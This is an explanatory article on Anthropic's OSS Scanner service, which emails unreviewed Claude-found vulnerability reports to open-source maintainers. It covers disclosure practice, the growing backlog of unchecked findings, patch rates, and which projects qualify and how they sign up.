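# OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free AI vulnerability scanning service for open-source projects

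## What OSS Scanner is and the practices it grew out of

OSS Scanner is a free service that searches open-source software for security flaws. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, launched it on 8 October 2026. The maintainers of an established open-source project, who look after its code and decide what changes go into it, can sign the project up. Claude models then scan the code from time to time, and Anthropic emails the maintainers reports on suspected flaws. Each report includes instructions for reproducing the flaw and a proposed fix if the model has produced one. No person checks the reports before they are sent.

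Anthropic promised scans by its "strongest models" in its launch post, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). These include Claude Mythos, a model that only vetted organisations can use directly. In the first news report of the launch, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, Sabin (2026) noted that without human review, some findings could be inaccurate. Anthropic is also keeping its slower route, in which outside security firms check findings before maintainers hear of them. On the new service's page, *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic calls it "an optional fast track" for projects that would rather get the reports early and do the checking themselves.

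OSS Scanner is part of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which the company announced the same day. The mission started in two areas, critical infrastructure and open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). In the first, a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already guard systems such as power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners, most of them consultancies, security companies and equipment makers. Sabin noted that Anthropic did not specify who would cover the program's computing costs. OSS Scanner is the service Anthropic launched for open-source software, and projects pay nothing for their scans.

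### Maintainers, bugs and vulnerabilities

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. Most other software depends on it, so a flaw in one small library can reach thousands of products whose makers have never read its code. Volunteers or nonprofit foundations often maintain even very widely used programs, as Anthropic noted in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and they may lack the staff to defend them thoroughly. Maintainers handle security reports in addition to reviewing proposed changes, fixing what breaks and releasing new versions.

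A bug makes a program misbehave, while a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. If only someone who already controlled the machine could have caused the crash, the flaw would have been a plain bug, since that person could switch the machine off anyway.

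Whether a bug is also a vulnerability depends on who can reach it. A project's threat model states which inputs and users it treats as hostile, and therefore which bugs it considers vulnerabilities. If a program crashes on a garbled settings file, that is a bug if only the program's owner writes the file, but it may be a vulnerability if strangers can supply one. An outsider who reads the code without knowing the threat model can describe a crash correctly and still be wrong to call it a security problem. On the public dashboard where it tracks its findings, Anthropic (2026) gives this as one reason maintainers decline to fix bugs that its reviewers have confirmed.

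### How a flaw normally gets reported

Someone who finds a vulnerability in other people's software normally tells the maintainers privately, because publishing it immediately would reveal it to attackers before users had a fix. The maintainers then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether they already know about it. If the report is valid, they write a fix (a patch) and release a new version, and the details become public later. Security researchers call this process coordinated disclosure.

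The finder usually sets a disclosure deadline so that a maintainer cannot delay dealing with a flaw indefinitely. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a long-standing convention of disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, around 45 days after the patch. The wait after the patch gives users time to install it.

Published vulnerabilities usually get an identifier so that people discussing or patching a flaw know they mean the same one. The best known is the CVE number, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A GHSA number identifies a security advisory issued through GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. One flaw can have both. For example, a memory error that Claude found in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, is listed as CVE-2026-56132 and GHSA-425r-vwq2-26qv. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether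 to create an advisory, and some release a fix without one. Other flaws receive an identifier before a patch exists, so the number of identifiers is not a reliable measure of the number of repairs. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic counted 733 identifiers for its findings but only 629 patched flaws.

Disclosure windows are becoming shorter than the conventional 90 days. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, Anthropic cut its window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Project Zero, Google's team for hunting unknown flaws, will shorten its window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Secrecy protects users only while nobody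 else has found the flaw, and AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same one. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives this greater likelihood as the reason for Anthropic's change.

Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms a finding before Anthropic reports it, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large volume of findings. OSS Scanner waives the human confirmation requirement for projects that ask it to.

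### OSS-Fuzz, the older free scanner

Google has offered open-source projects free automated testing through OSS-Fuzz since 2016. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the service has discovered more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. OSS-Fuzz uses a technique called fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and monitors it for errors. To make errors visible, the testers first compile the program with sanitizers, which insert checks around risky steps such as reading and writing memory. When an input makes the program touch memory it should not, a check halts the program and prints an error report. That input becomes the reproducer, a file anyone can use to trigger the flaw. OSS-Fuzz sends it to the developers and then keeps testing the project to see whether their patch worked.

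OSS Scanner is set up in much the same way, with entry criteria that Anthropic based on Google's, but its findings are different. Everything a fuzzer reports starts from a crash that has already happened on a real input. Claude can read code and reason about what might go wrong, so some of its findings are crashes and others are conjectures. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate, its term for a finding nobody has checked yet, as a distinct "crash or vulnerability hypothesis". The missing human check matters more for OSS Scanner than it would for a fuzzer because a hypothesis still has to be tested.

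In return, a project gets a scanner that can find flaws other tools miss. Anthropic says Claude Mythos found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a very common program for encoding and decoding video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Many serious flaws also never cause a crash. Anthropic's dashboard lists one in the chat software Rocket.Chat that let an attacker skip the login and gain administrator rights. The program runs normally throughout such an attack, so a sanitizer that watches for memory errors would not detect it.

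### From invented reports to accurate ones

Maintainers first encountered language models in security work as a nuisance. People asked a chatbot to find security holes in a well-known project and submitted its answer, which was often a fluent, detailed description of a flaw that did not exist. A maintainer may need hours to confirm that a report is false, even if it took only a minute to produce. In a July 2025 blog post, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool and code library for transferring data, complained about these invented reports and called them "slop", slang for careless AI output. Anthropic linked to the post when it launched OSS Scanner. In early 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, the cash reward it had paid for confirmed vulnerabilities.

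In *ignore the slop*, a post of 22 October, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the made-up reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. In the preceding few months curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all involving AI to some extent. He found them typically accurate but far too long, with hundreds of lines that were often repetitive. They tended to come with good reproducers, which used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work. The models were still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, though he added that human reporters are too.

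This is strong testimony because Stenberg had been one of the loudest critics of AI reports, and he was writing about all the reports curl received, whoever sent them. Some readers wanted him to ignore AI reports on principle, but he refused because a real vulnerability endangers curl's users no matter what found it. Real reports are in some ways harder for a small team to handle than invented ones, because maintainers can quickly close an invented report once they learn to recognise it, but they must act on a real one.

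OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web's secure traffic, has gone through the same change. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenSSL's Anton Arapov recalled AI reports from about 18 months earlier as "appalling". He now rates Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as those from people and sometimes better. An engineer can verify a flaw right away when the report includes a working exploit. Arapov's comment is more relevant to OSS Scanner than Stenberg's post because it covers unreviewed output from Anthropic's own models, but it is one engineer's impression, with no count of good and bad reports.

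Anthropic wrote that language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The benchmark consists of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz and since fixed by the developers. In the main task that Wang and colleagues set up, an AI agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, including its type, cause and approximate location. The agent must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 17.9% of the time, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning succeeded 22.0% of the time.

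"Finding" is a generous word for what CyberGym's headline score measures, because the main task tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has already described to it. OSS Scanner's models start without a description and must decide whether there is a flaw at all. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. Since every task contains a real vulnerability, the score doesn't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about sound code, which maintainers would most want to know before agreeing to unreviewed reports.

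The jump is still impressive. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite. Even the 2025 agents, which scored around 20%, found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities when the researchers ran them on 431 projects without vulnerability descriptions. A newer benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what OSS Scanner does. It tests agents on finding, triggering and patching flaws, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects.

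### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos is the family of Anthropic models with the strongest hacking skills. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public, because attackers could use those skills too and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted to prevent that. It is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its security skills to its ability to code and reason. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering. They included the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, and some were in every major operating system and web browser. By August there was a successor, Mythos 5, and the public could use a version called Claude Fable 5, which blocks security work that has both defensive and offensive uses. Since October, vetted security professionals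 have been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 through a scheme that Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

Most maintainers, then, cannot simply run Mythos on their own code. OSS Scanner gives them the model's findings without access to the model. Anthropic had made a general case for this kind of arrangement in August, arguing that direct access is the most dangerous because a malicious user can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower when people receive only a specific output such as a patch. This reasoning fits OSS Scanner fairly well, but its reports are themselves sensitive because they explain how to trigger flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

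Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first attempt to use Mythos for defence, began the day the company revealed the model. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and half a dozen other partners received access so they could search their own systems, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. The project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to dig.watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme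 for critical infrastructure*. In October Anthropic began moving the project's members into the Cyber Verification Program.

Alongside the partners' work, Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects and sent its findings through the human-reviewed route. Better models could not remove the human work this required. A person had to reproduce each finding, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write a report, and a maintainer had to design the patch. Several maintainers told Anthropic they lacked capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

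Other projects asked for everything the model had found in their software, reviewed or not, and those requests led Anthropic to build OSS Scanner, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. The company had been granting such requests for months, and by 22 May it had passed on 1,129 unvetted bugs, 175 of which Mythos Preview rated high or critical. With some maintainers asking for fewer reports and others for all of them, Anthropic made the new service opt-in.

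## The backlog of unchecked findings

By the time Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, its models had produced far more suspected flaws than people had checked. On 2 October 2026, six days before the launch, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 29,439 suspected flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,123. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The dashboard covers the whole disclosure programme since November 2025 and has no separate figures for OSS Scanner.

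### What each count includes

The dashboard has six main counts, shown below with Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026. These still appeared to be the latest figures at the end of that month, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated them.

| Stage | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model has produced, including those people have since checked |
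| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm has examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged to be real bugs |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic or a firm has sent to maintainers, with or without a review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reported findings to which a maintainer has responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings for which maintainers have since released a fix |

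A finding can reach a maintainer in two ways, so these stages do not form a single sequence. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 1,862 went through the human-reviewed route. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, though no firm had confirmed them. In May, Anthropic labelled the direct reports as sent to maintainers "at their request". The November label omits those words, and the text beside it treats a maintainer's request as only one of the occasions for a direct report. Anthropic may have changed the wording just to cover OSS Scanner, whose users sign up for an ongoing service instead of asking for a particular batch.

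The firms confirm a bug when they reproduce it and judge it to be real, but only the maintainer can say whether the project already knew about it or considers it worth fixing. Anthropic counts known bugs and those the project won't prioritize as confirmed, so the 94.2% of reviewed candidates that passed may include such bugs. Anthropic calls the confirmed count only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to show progress.

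Anthropic also calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, though the public may not be able to read about it for months. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed this out on a security mailing list the day after Anthropic published the dashboard in May.

An acknowledgement shows only that a maintainer replied, possibly to say the report was wrong. A patch counts even if the maintainer never replied, but only if it landed after the report was sent, according to Anthropic's glossary. Anthropic has to use Claude to look for unannounced fixes, so it probably misses a few. The patch count also doesn't show how many users have installed the new version.

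By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, but only 281 had received any reports. The 281 is sometimes mistaken for the number scanned. The other 700 or more may still have had flaws, since their candidate findings could have been waiting for a review or for someone to send the report. By 2 November, 680 projects had received reports.

### From May to November

Three of Anthropic's updates show how the backlog developed. In the row for reports sent after review, the October figure is the total number of reports minus the direct ones, and the figures for the other two months are Anthropic's own counts.

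| | 22 May | 2 October | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 29,439 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,123 | 6,376 |
| Share of candidates reviewed | 8% | 21% | 17% |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,333 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 4,824 | 3,225 |
| All reported | 1,596 | 6,157 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 516 | 629 |

The May figures cover only Claude Mythos Preview, while the later ones include other Claude models, so some of the growth since May may come from counting more models. The October and November figures have the same scope, but Anthropic removed duplicates from the reporting counts in between, so the fall in reports does not mean that it withdrew any.

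Over the summer, the firms reviewed candidates almost as fast as the models produced them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 candidates as of the 26 August update. The firms had reviewed 5,008 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Over the three months to that update, the number of candidates grew by 3,134 and the number of reviews by 3,108, which left the earlier backlog of about 21,000 almost unchanged.

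Reviews slowed in October while the models added candidates faster. Between 26 August and 2 October, the models added 3,286 candidates and the firms reviewed 1,115. In the month to 2 November, the models added 8,527 and the firms reviewed 253, or about one for every 34 new ones. The share of all candidates that had been reviewed fell from 20.8% to 16.8% over that month.

Anthropic does not explain the October figures on its dashboard. OSS Scanner began on October 8, and its first scans may account for many of the new candidates, but outsiders cannot check this without separate figures. The reviewers may have spent the month on other work, such as writing up bugs that the firms had already confirmed. That would be consistent with the rise in reports sent through the human-reviewed route, which increased by 529, more than twice the increase in reviews. One month is too short to establish a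 trend, especially since Anthropic updates the dashboard in bulk.

### How many candidates nobody has checked

The 29,439 candidates in the October update are a running total of everything the models had produced. The firms had already reviewed 6,123 of them, leaving 23,316 without an outside review. Anthropic had also sent 4,824 findings directly to maintainers, who could check them themselves. That left 18,492 that had neither gone through a review nor reached a maintainer.

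The second subtraction is correct only if no finding was both reviewed by a firm and reported directly. There was probably some overlap, because a firm could review a bug that Anthropic had already reported. Any overlap would make the untouched backlog larger than 18,492, up to 23,316.

The same calculation for 2 November gives 37,966 − 6,376 − 3,225 = 28,365. This may be too high, because Anthropic had just removed many duplicates from the count of direct reports but did not say whether it had also removed them from the candidates. If it had not, the 28,365 includes candidates that maintainers had already received. Using October's 4,824 direct reports instead gives 26,766. Around 27,000 or 28,000 candidates had probably not been sent to anyone, though the number could be higher if the two routes overlapped much.

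The calculation gives 19,990 for May, so the untouched backlog appears to have shrunk slightly between May and October, then grown by almost half in a month. Over the summer, the firms reviewed 4,223 more findings and Anthropic sent another 3,695 directly. Without those direct reports, the backlog would have grown. Some of them later turned out to be duplicates, so the real improvement was smaller, and there may have been none.

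Even if the models had stopped finding anything on 2 November, reviewing 28,365 candidates would have taken about two and a half years at the average pace from May to October, and more than nine years at October's pace.

The backlog contains fewer vulnerabilities than candidates, because some candidates are wrong and others describe the same bug. Many also concern minor flaws. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks known vulnerabilities, noted in June that many of the 23,019 candidates might be ruled out in triage, but that this would not shrink the problem much if the rest proved valid as often as those already reviewed.

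The firms also prioritized candidates with higher severity ratings. As of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 (28%) of the 6,202 candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, but only about 150 (less than 1%) of the nearly 17,000 it rated lower. Most of the unchecked candidates were therefore ones the model had rated medium or low, about four-fifths on the same assumption as before.

That still left more than 4,000 candidates with high or critical ratings that nobody had examined. From the results so far, Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 were real flaws of high or critical severity. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 at that level. If the projection was right, some 2,800 serious flaws in widely used software were still unreviewed and, apart from a small number that Anthropic had sent directly, unreported. The projection depends on the unreviewed candidates being as likely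 to be serious flaws as the reviewed ones, and they might be less likely if the firms started with the most convincing.

### The November recount

The cumulative total of reported findings fell from 6,157 in October to 5,087 in November. Direct reports fell from 4,824 to 3,225, and acknowledged findings also fell. Anthropic explained that it had marked many reported findings as duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting them. It also stopped counting some findings that it had withdrawn.

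A duplicate here is a bug that Anthropic recorded more than once. Duplicates arise easily because one faulty line of code may cause crashes in several places, and a model that sees only the crashes may describe each as a separate flaw. Anthropic keeps one entry and records the disclosure under it. It withdraws findings for other reasons, such as when the finding was mistaken or someone outside Anthropic had already reported the bug. Some withdrawals are only bookkeeping, because editing a finding's details creates a new entry and retires the old one.

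According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's detailed ledger of findings marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn on 2 November. In August it had marked 245 as withdrawn and two as "merged", a label that may not mean the same as "duplicate".

The recount mainly affected unreviewed reports. Their number fell by 1,599, a third of October's figure, while the number sent after review kept rising. Anthropic must have removed more than 1,599 if it sent any new unreviewed reports during October. At the launch, it had said that maintainers who asked for bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports, but these probably described closer to 3,000 different bugs. Maintainers who received duplicates had to work out for themselves that two reports described the same bug, or fix the bug and then discover that other reports no longer applied.

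VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead attributes the jump in duplicates to delay, on the grounds that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the bug first. This doesn't fit Anthropic's definition of a ledger duplicate as a repeat of one of its own findings. A bug that an outsider had already reported would belong among the withdrawn entries, and there were far fewer of those.

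But VulnCheck is right that delay is dangerous. In the August data, Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had published details of only a small part of its findings by then, so there may have been more. Delay wastes reviewers' time on bugs that maintainers have already found, and it gives attackers more time to find and exploit bugs first.

After the recount, none of these totals can be treated as final. The number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433 between 26 August and 2 November, while the number reviewed rose by only 1,368. New reviews alone could not have added that many confirmed findings, so Anthropic or the firms must have revised some earlier verdicts or removed some earlier reviews. The candidate total may need a similar correction. It is supposed to include only distinct findings, but Anthropic discovered many of the duplicates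 only after sending them, and most candidates have had much less scrutiny than the findings it sent.

### Confirmed flaws that maintainers have not heard about

Adding reviewers would not by itself clear the backlog, because many findings stall after review. By 2 November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the human-reviewed route. The gap of 4,147 was up from 1,259 in May, when 1,726 findings had been confirmed and 467 reported.

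Many, but not all, of the 4,147 findings in this gap are waiting to be reported. The confirmed total includes bugs that other people had already reported, and may include some of the duplicates that Anthropic later found. A firm may also have confirmed a bug that Anthropic had already sent directly. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms have confirmed "many additional bugs" that they have not reported because of limited capacity. In May, it said it was trying to disclose 827 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity as quickly as possible. These made up about two-thirds of the gap at the time.

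The shortage is partly at Anthropic, where people have to prepare each report, and partly among the maintainers. Anthropic decides whom to contact based on how severe the findings are and how many reports a project already has. If a project can handle five reports a month, confirming fifty of its bugs mostly adds to a queue. Holding reports back spares the maintainers extra work but leaves users exposed to verified flaws. OSS Scanner avoids the queues on both sides for projects that join it.

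### Why so few flaws have patches

By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%, up from 6% in May and 8% in October. The recount accounts for part of the increase since October. With October's total of 6,157 reports, the November rate would be 10%.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, Anthropic was probably missing some unannounced fixes, and maintainers already had more security work than they could handle. The first reason has since become much weaker. Every report sent by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by 20 August, and on 26 August the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all of those patches were for the 1,596 findings reported by May, about three-quarters of that group still had no fix. Some will never need one, because the report was wrong, repeated another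 or described something the maintainer does not consider a problem. But high- and critical-severity flaws were also overdue, and on 16 November Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish the details.

Maintainers patched a much larger share of the severe bugs than of the others. By 22 May they had patched 75 of an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs (14%), but only 22 of the roughly 1,070 others (2%). The overall patch rate therefore depends heavily on the severity of the bugs Anthropic reports, and most of its direct reports in May were of medium or low severity.

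VulnCheck is much more pessimistic about the repairs. It counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, only 15 more than in its previous count, and called the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck got its figures by looking up the status of individual entries in the ledger. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had pointed out the mismatch in September, when the latest data, from August, showed 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Garrity suspected that Anthropic was not reviewing the ledger carefully enough. Anthropic's glossary does not explain the difference. If Anthropic has counted correctly, the dashboard is the better guide to how many patches exist, but outsiders can examine only the patches whose details Anthropic has published.

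Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to the maintainers, who cannot fix bugs they haven't been told about. The comparison is more reasonable for judging the whole programme, because listing a suspected flaw protects no one until someone fixes it. Repairs are slow on either comparison. Maintainers released 113 of the counted patches between 2 October and 2 November. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 reported findings would take more than three years, although many may not need a patch.

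Writing patches explains only part of the delay. High- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update. That average covers the bugs maintainers had fixed early in the programme, so harder ones may well take longer. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's paid tool for scanning one's own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a less capable model in the tool's first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the programme's findings. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to who does the work. A company can assign staff to fix its own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and must go through coordinated disclosure.

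The maintainers had also responded to a smaller share of the reported findings, 71% in November compared with 91% in May. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the recount changed the number of both reports and responses, but they fit with Anthropic's remark that maintainers are receiving more security findings than before. OSS Scanner can get a finding to a project sooner, and a proposed fix may save its maintainers some work, but they still have to decide whether the bug is real, test the fix and release it.

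## Which projects can join

OSS Scanner is for established projects whose flaws could harm many people. Anthropic took the entry criterion from OSS-Fuzz, which accepts projects with "a critical impact on infrastructure and user security". A project has a stronger case if many users or other projects depend on it and if attackers could reach it remotely, for example through a library that reads files from untrusted sources.

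Anthropic judges each application individually, considering the project's age, how often the maintainers update it, how widely people use it, and how much security depends on it and in which sectors. It also looks at the number of GitHub stars and forks, which roughly shows how many people have bookmarked or copied the code. A commonly accepted open-source licence and a complete application both help.

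Anthropic also looks at the criticality score, a measure from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines signals such as a project's age, its number of contributors, how often its code changes and how many other projects mention it. The scale is logarithmic, so going from 10 contributors to 100 raises the score about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

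Anthropic calls its decision on which projects to accept "holistic" and hopes to standardise the process further. For now, maintainers cannot tell in advance whether their project will qualify. If a project's importance to security isn't obvious, Anthropic encourages its maintainers to explain it in a short sentence.

Brand-new projects usually don't qualify, even if their developers want to build securely from the start. Anthropic also leaves out most forks, which are copies of a project that other people develop separately. A fork that has barely changed shares most of its flaws with the original, so scanning both would mostly repeat the work. A fork can join if it has become clearly different and meets the criteria on its own. LibreSSL, which developers split from OpenSSL in 2014 and have changed heavily since, would be a plausible candidate.

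### Three illustrations

Three made-up projects show how Anthropic would probably apply the criteria. The easiest to accept is a ten-year-old library that decodes images for web browsers and chat apps. An attacker can send a malicious image to a stranger, and one flaw could affect every app that includes the library.

Anthropic would probably refuse a three-month-old cryptography library because it has few users so far, even though flaws in it could expose their secrets. A scan is especially useful before other projects adopt a library, while its developers can still change the design easily. But most new libraries never become widely used, so if Anthropic accepted them, it would do much of its scanning on code that hardly anyone runs.

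The hardest case is a small library that two volunteers maintain and thousands of programs depend on. The number of dependents counts strongly in its favour, but its criticality score may understate its importance because the score also rises with frequent changes and many contributors. The volunteers would do well to explain in their application which programs rely on the library.

Anthropic doesn't list team size as a factor, so the library could qualify. But Anthropic wrote that it built the service for projects "already able to keep up with verified high/critical vulnerability reports". If the two volunteers have a backlog of confirmed flaws, unreviewed reports will add to it. If the library is small and rarely has problems, they may be able to keep up. Anthropic seems to leave this judgement mostly to the maintainers, though it could consider their capacity when deciding on an application.

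### How to sign up

Only a project's core maintainers can sign it up. They open a pull request on the service's GitHub repository, which means they propose a change that Anthropic can accept or reject. The German-language article *OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage* (KIberblick, 2026) describes what they have to supply:

- a configuration file, `project.yaml`, in a new folder for the project
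- the address of the project's code
- a contact address
- a Dockerfile, which is a set of instructions for installing everything the project needs and building it, so that the models can run the code during a scan.

This is less work than joining OSS-Fuzz, whose users usually also have to write small test programs that feed the fuzzer's random inputs into their code.

Anthropic manually checks that the applicant is a core maintainer. Otherwise, an impostor could enrol someone else's project and collect instructions for triggering unfixed flaws. Requiring a core maintainer to apply also prevents a company from enrolling a library just because its products depend on it. The company would have to persuade the maintainers to apply. Anthropic can withdraw its acceptance of a project at any time.

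### The first projects

The repository had received 116 pull requests by 9 October, the day after the launch. On 10 October, KIberblick found nine projects listed there.

| Project | What it is |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core | The main software for running a node in the Bitcoin network |
| Botan | A cryptography library |
| Homebrew | A tool for installing software on macOS and Linux |
| libheif | A library for reading and writing HEIF images, a format iPhones use for photos |
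| NestJS | A framework for building server software |
| NSS | Mozilla's cryptography library, which Firefox uses |
| Nuclei | A tool that checks websites and networks for vulnerabilities |
| nvm | A tool for switching between versions of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser |
| ZMap | A tool for scanning the entire internet |

Applications had been open for only two days and Anthropic was checking applicants by hand, so the difference between 116 and nine does not mean that it rejected all the others. Some of the pull requests may also have been corrections or repeat attempts. Even if all 116 were separate projects and Anthropic accepted every one, they would be far fewer than the 680 projects that had received findings through its wider disclosure programme by 2 November.

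Judging by the nine projects, Anthropic seems to interpret the entry test fairly loosely. Botan, libheif and NSS fit it closely because they process untrusted data and many other programs include them. nvm is harder to attack remotely, since developers run it on their own machines, but a flaw in it could still put many of those machines at risk. Homebrew, NestJS and nvm are written mostly in Ruby, TypeScript and shell script respectively, where the memory errors that OSS-Fuzz is best at catching are rare, so a scanner that reads code is more useful to them than a fuzzer.

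At least two of the nine had experience with Anthropic's findings. Anthropic's dashboard lists a memory error in NSS and a flaw in Botan that let an attacker completely bypass its checks on certificates, which programs use to confirm who they are connecting to.

The list does not include everyone who has tried the scanner. It did not include curl, although the scanner had already found a serious flaw in curl. OpenSSL was also missing, although its engineer Anton Arapov was one of the first testers, according to *Anthropic lanza OSS Scanner* (Blanco, 2026).

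### Pausing and leaving

Maintainers can pause the service by adding the line `disabled: true` to their configuration file, or leave it by deleting their project's folder. Either change takes another pull request. Pausing may be especially useful after the first scan, which can produce many reports at once, because maintainers can work through them before more arrive.

A project that opts out stops receiving unreviewed reports. It goes back to receiving reports only through Anthropic's standard disclosure process, as Pogorelec explains. Anthropic can therefore still scan the code and report flaws that its reviewers confirm.

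### Does the service help the projects that need it most?

KIberblick argues that OSS Scanner helps the projects that need it least. It names PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl as examples of projects that already keep up with serious reports. Even a widely used library that two people maintain after work stays on the slower route and has to wait until someone at Anthropic has time for its findings.

Open-source projects rely mostly on unpaid volunteers and are short of help. Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security. Its guide *Handling Your First GHSA* forecasts that the CVE program will publish around 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than in any previous year. By 29 October the count was 88,601, up 125% on the same date in 2025. Many of these flaws are in open-source projects. In its announcement of the Cyber Mission, Anthropic wrote that the open-source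 community had "faced severe resource shortages" and that current conditions were making them worse.

Anthropic aims the service at projects with spare capacity because many others are already overwhelmed by the reports they receive. If a team cannot fix the serious flaws that reviewers have confirmed, sending it unconfirmed ones as well could delay those repairs, since volunteers would have to check whether a medium-severity report is real while a known critical flaw remained open. Joining OSS Scanner could therefore make such a team's software less safe, at least for a while.

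The human-reviewed route remains open to these projects, and they don't have to apply for it. It has reached small projects such as dnsmasq, a widely used network program written largely by one developer. The dashboard's published flaws include two in dnsmasq. One let an attacker hang the program, and the other was a memory error in a part that runs with high privileges.

But the slower route does little to address KIberblick's complaint about waiting. Because of the backlog of confirmed findings, a small project may wait months for a report, and until then its maintainers won't know there is anything to ask about.

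OSS Scanner could shorten this wait indirectly, because security firms can spend more time on other projects' findings if well-staffed projects check their own. The dashboard's first-month figures are mixed, and it would take several more months of data to tell whether small projects are benefiting.

KIberblick's objection is also more about what projects need than what their users need. OpenSSL may have more engineers than a two-person library, but a flaw in it can expose a large part of the web. Finding that flaw early could protect more people than finding several in less common software, even though OpenSSL's developers need help less. The objection is strongest for small libraries that are as widely used as the big projects, since their users face similar risks and fewer people can fix the code.

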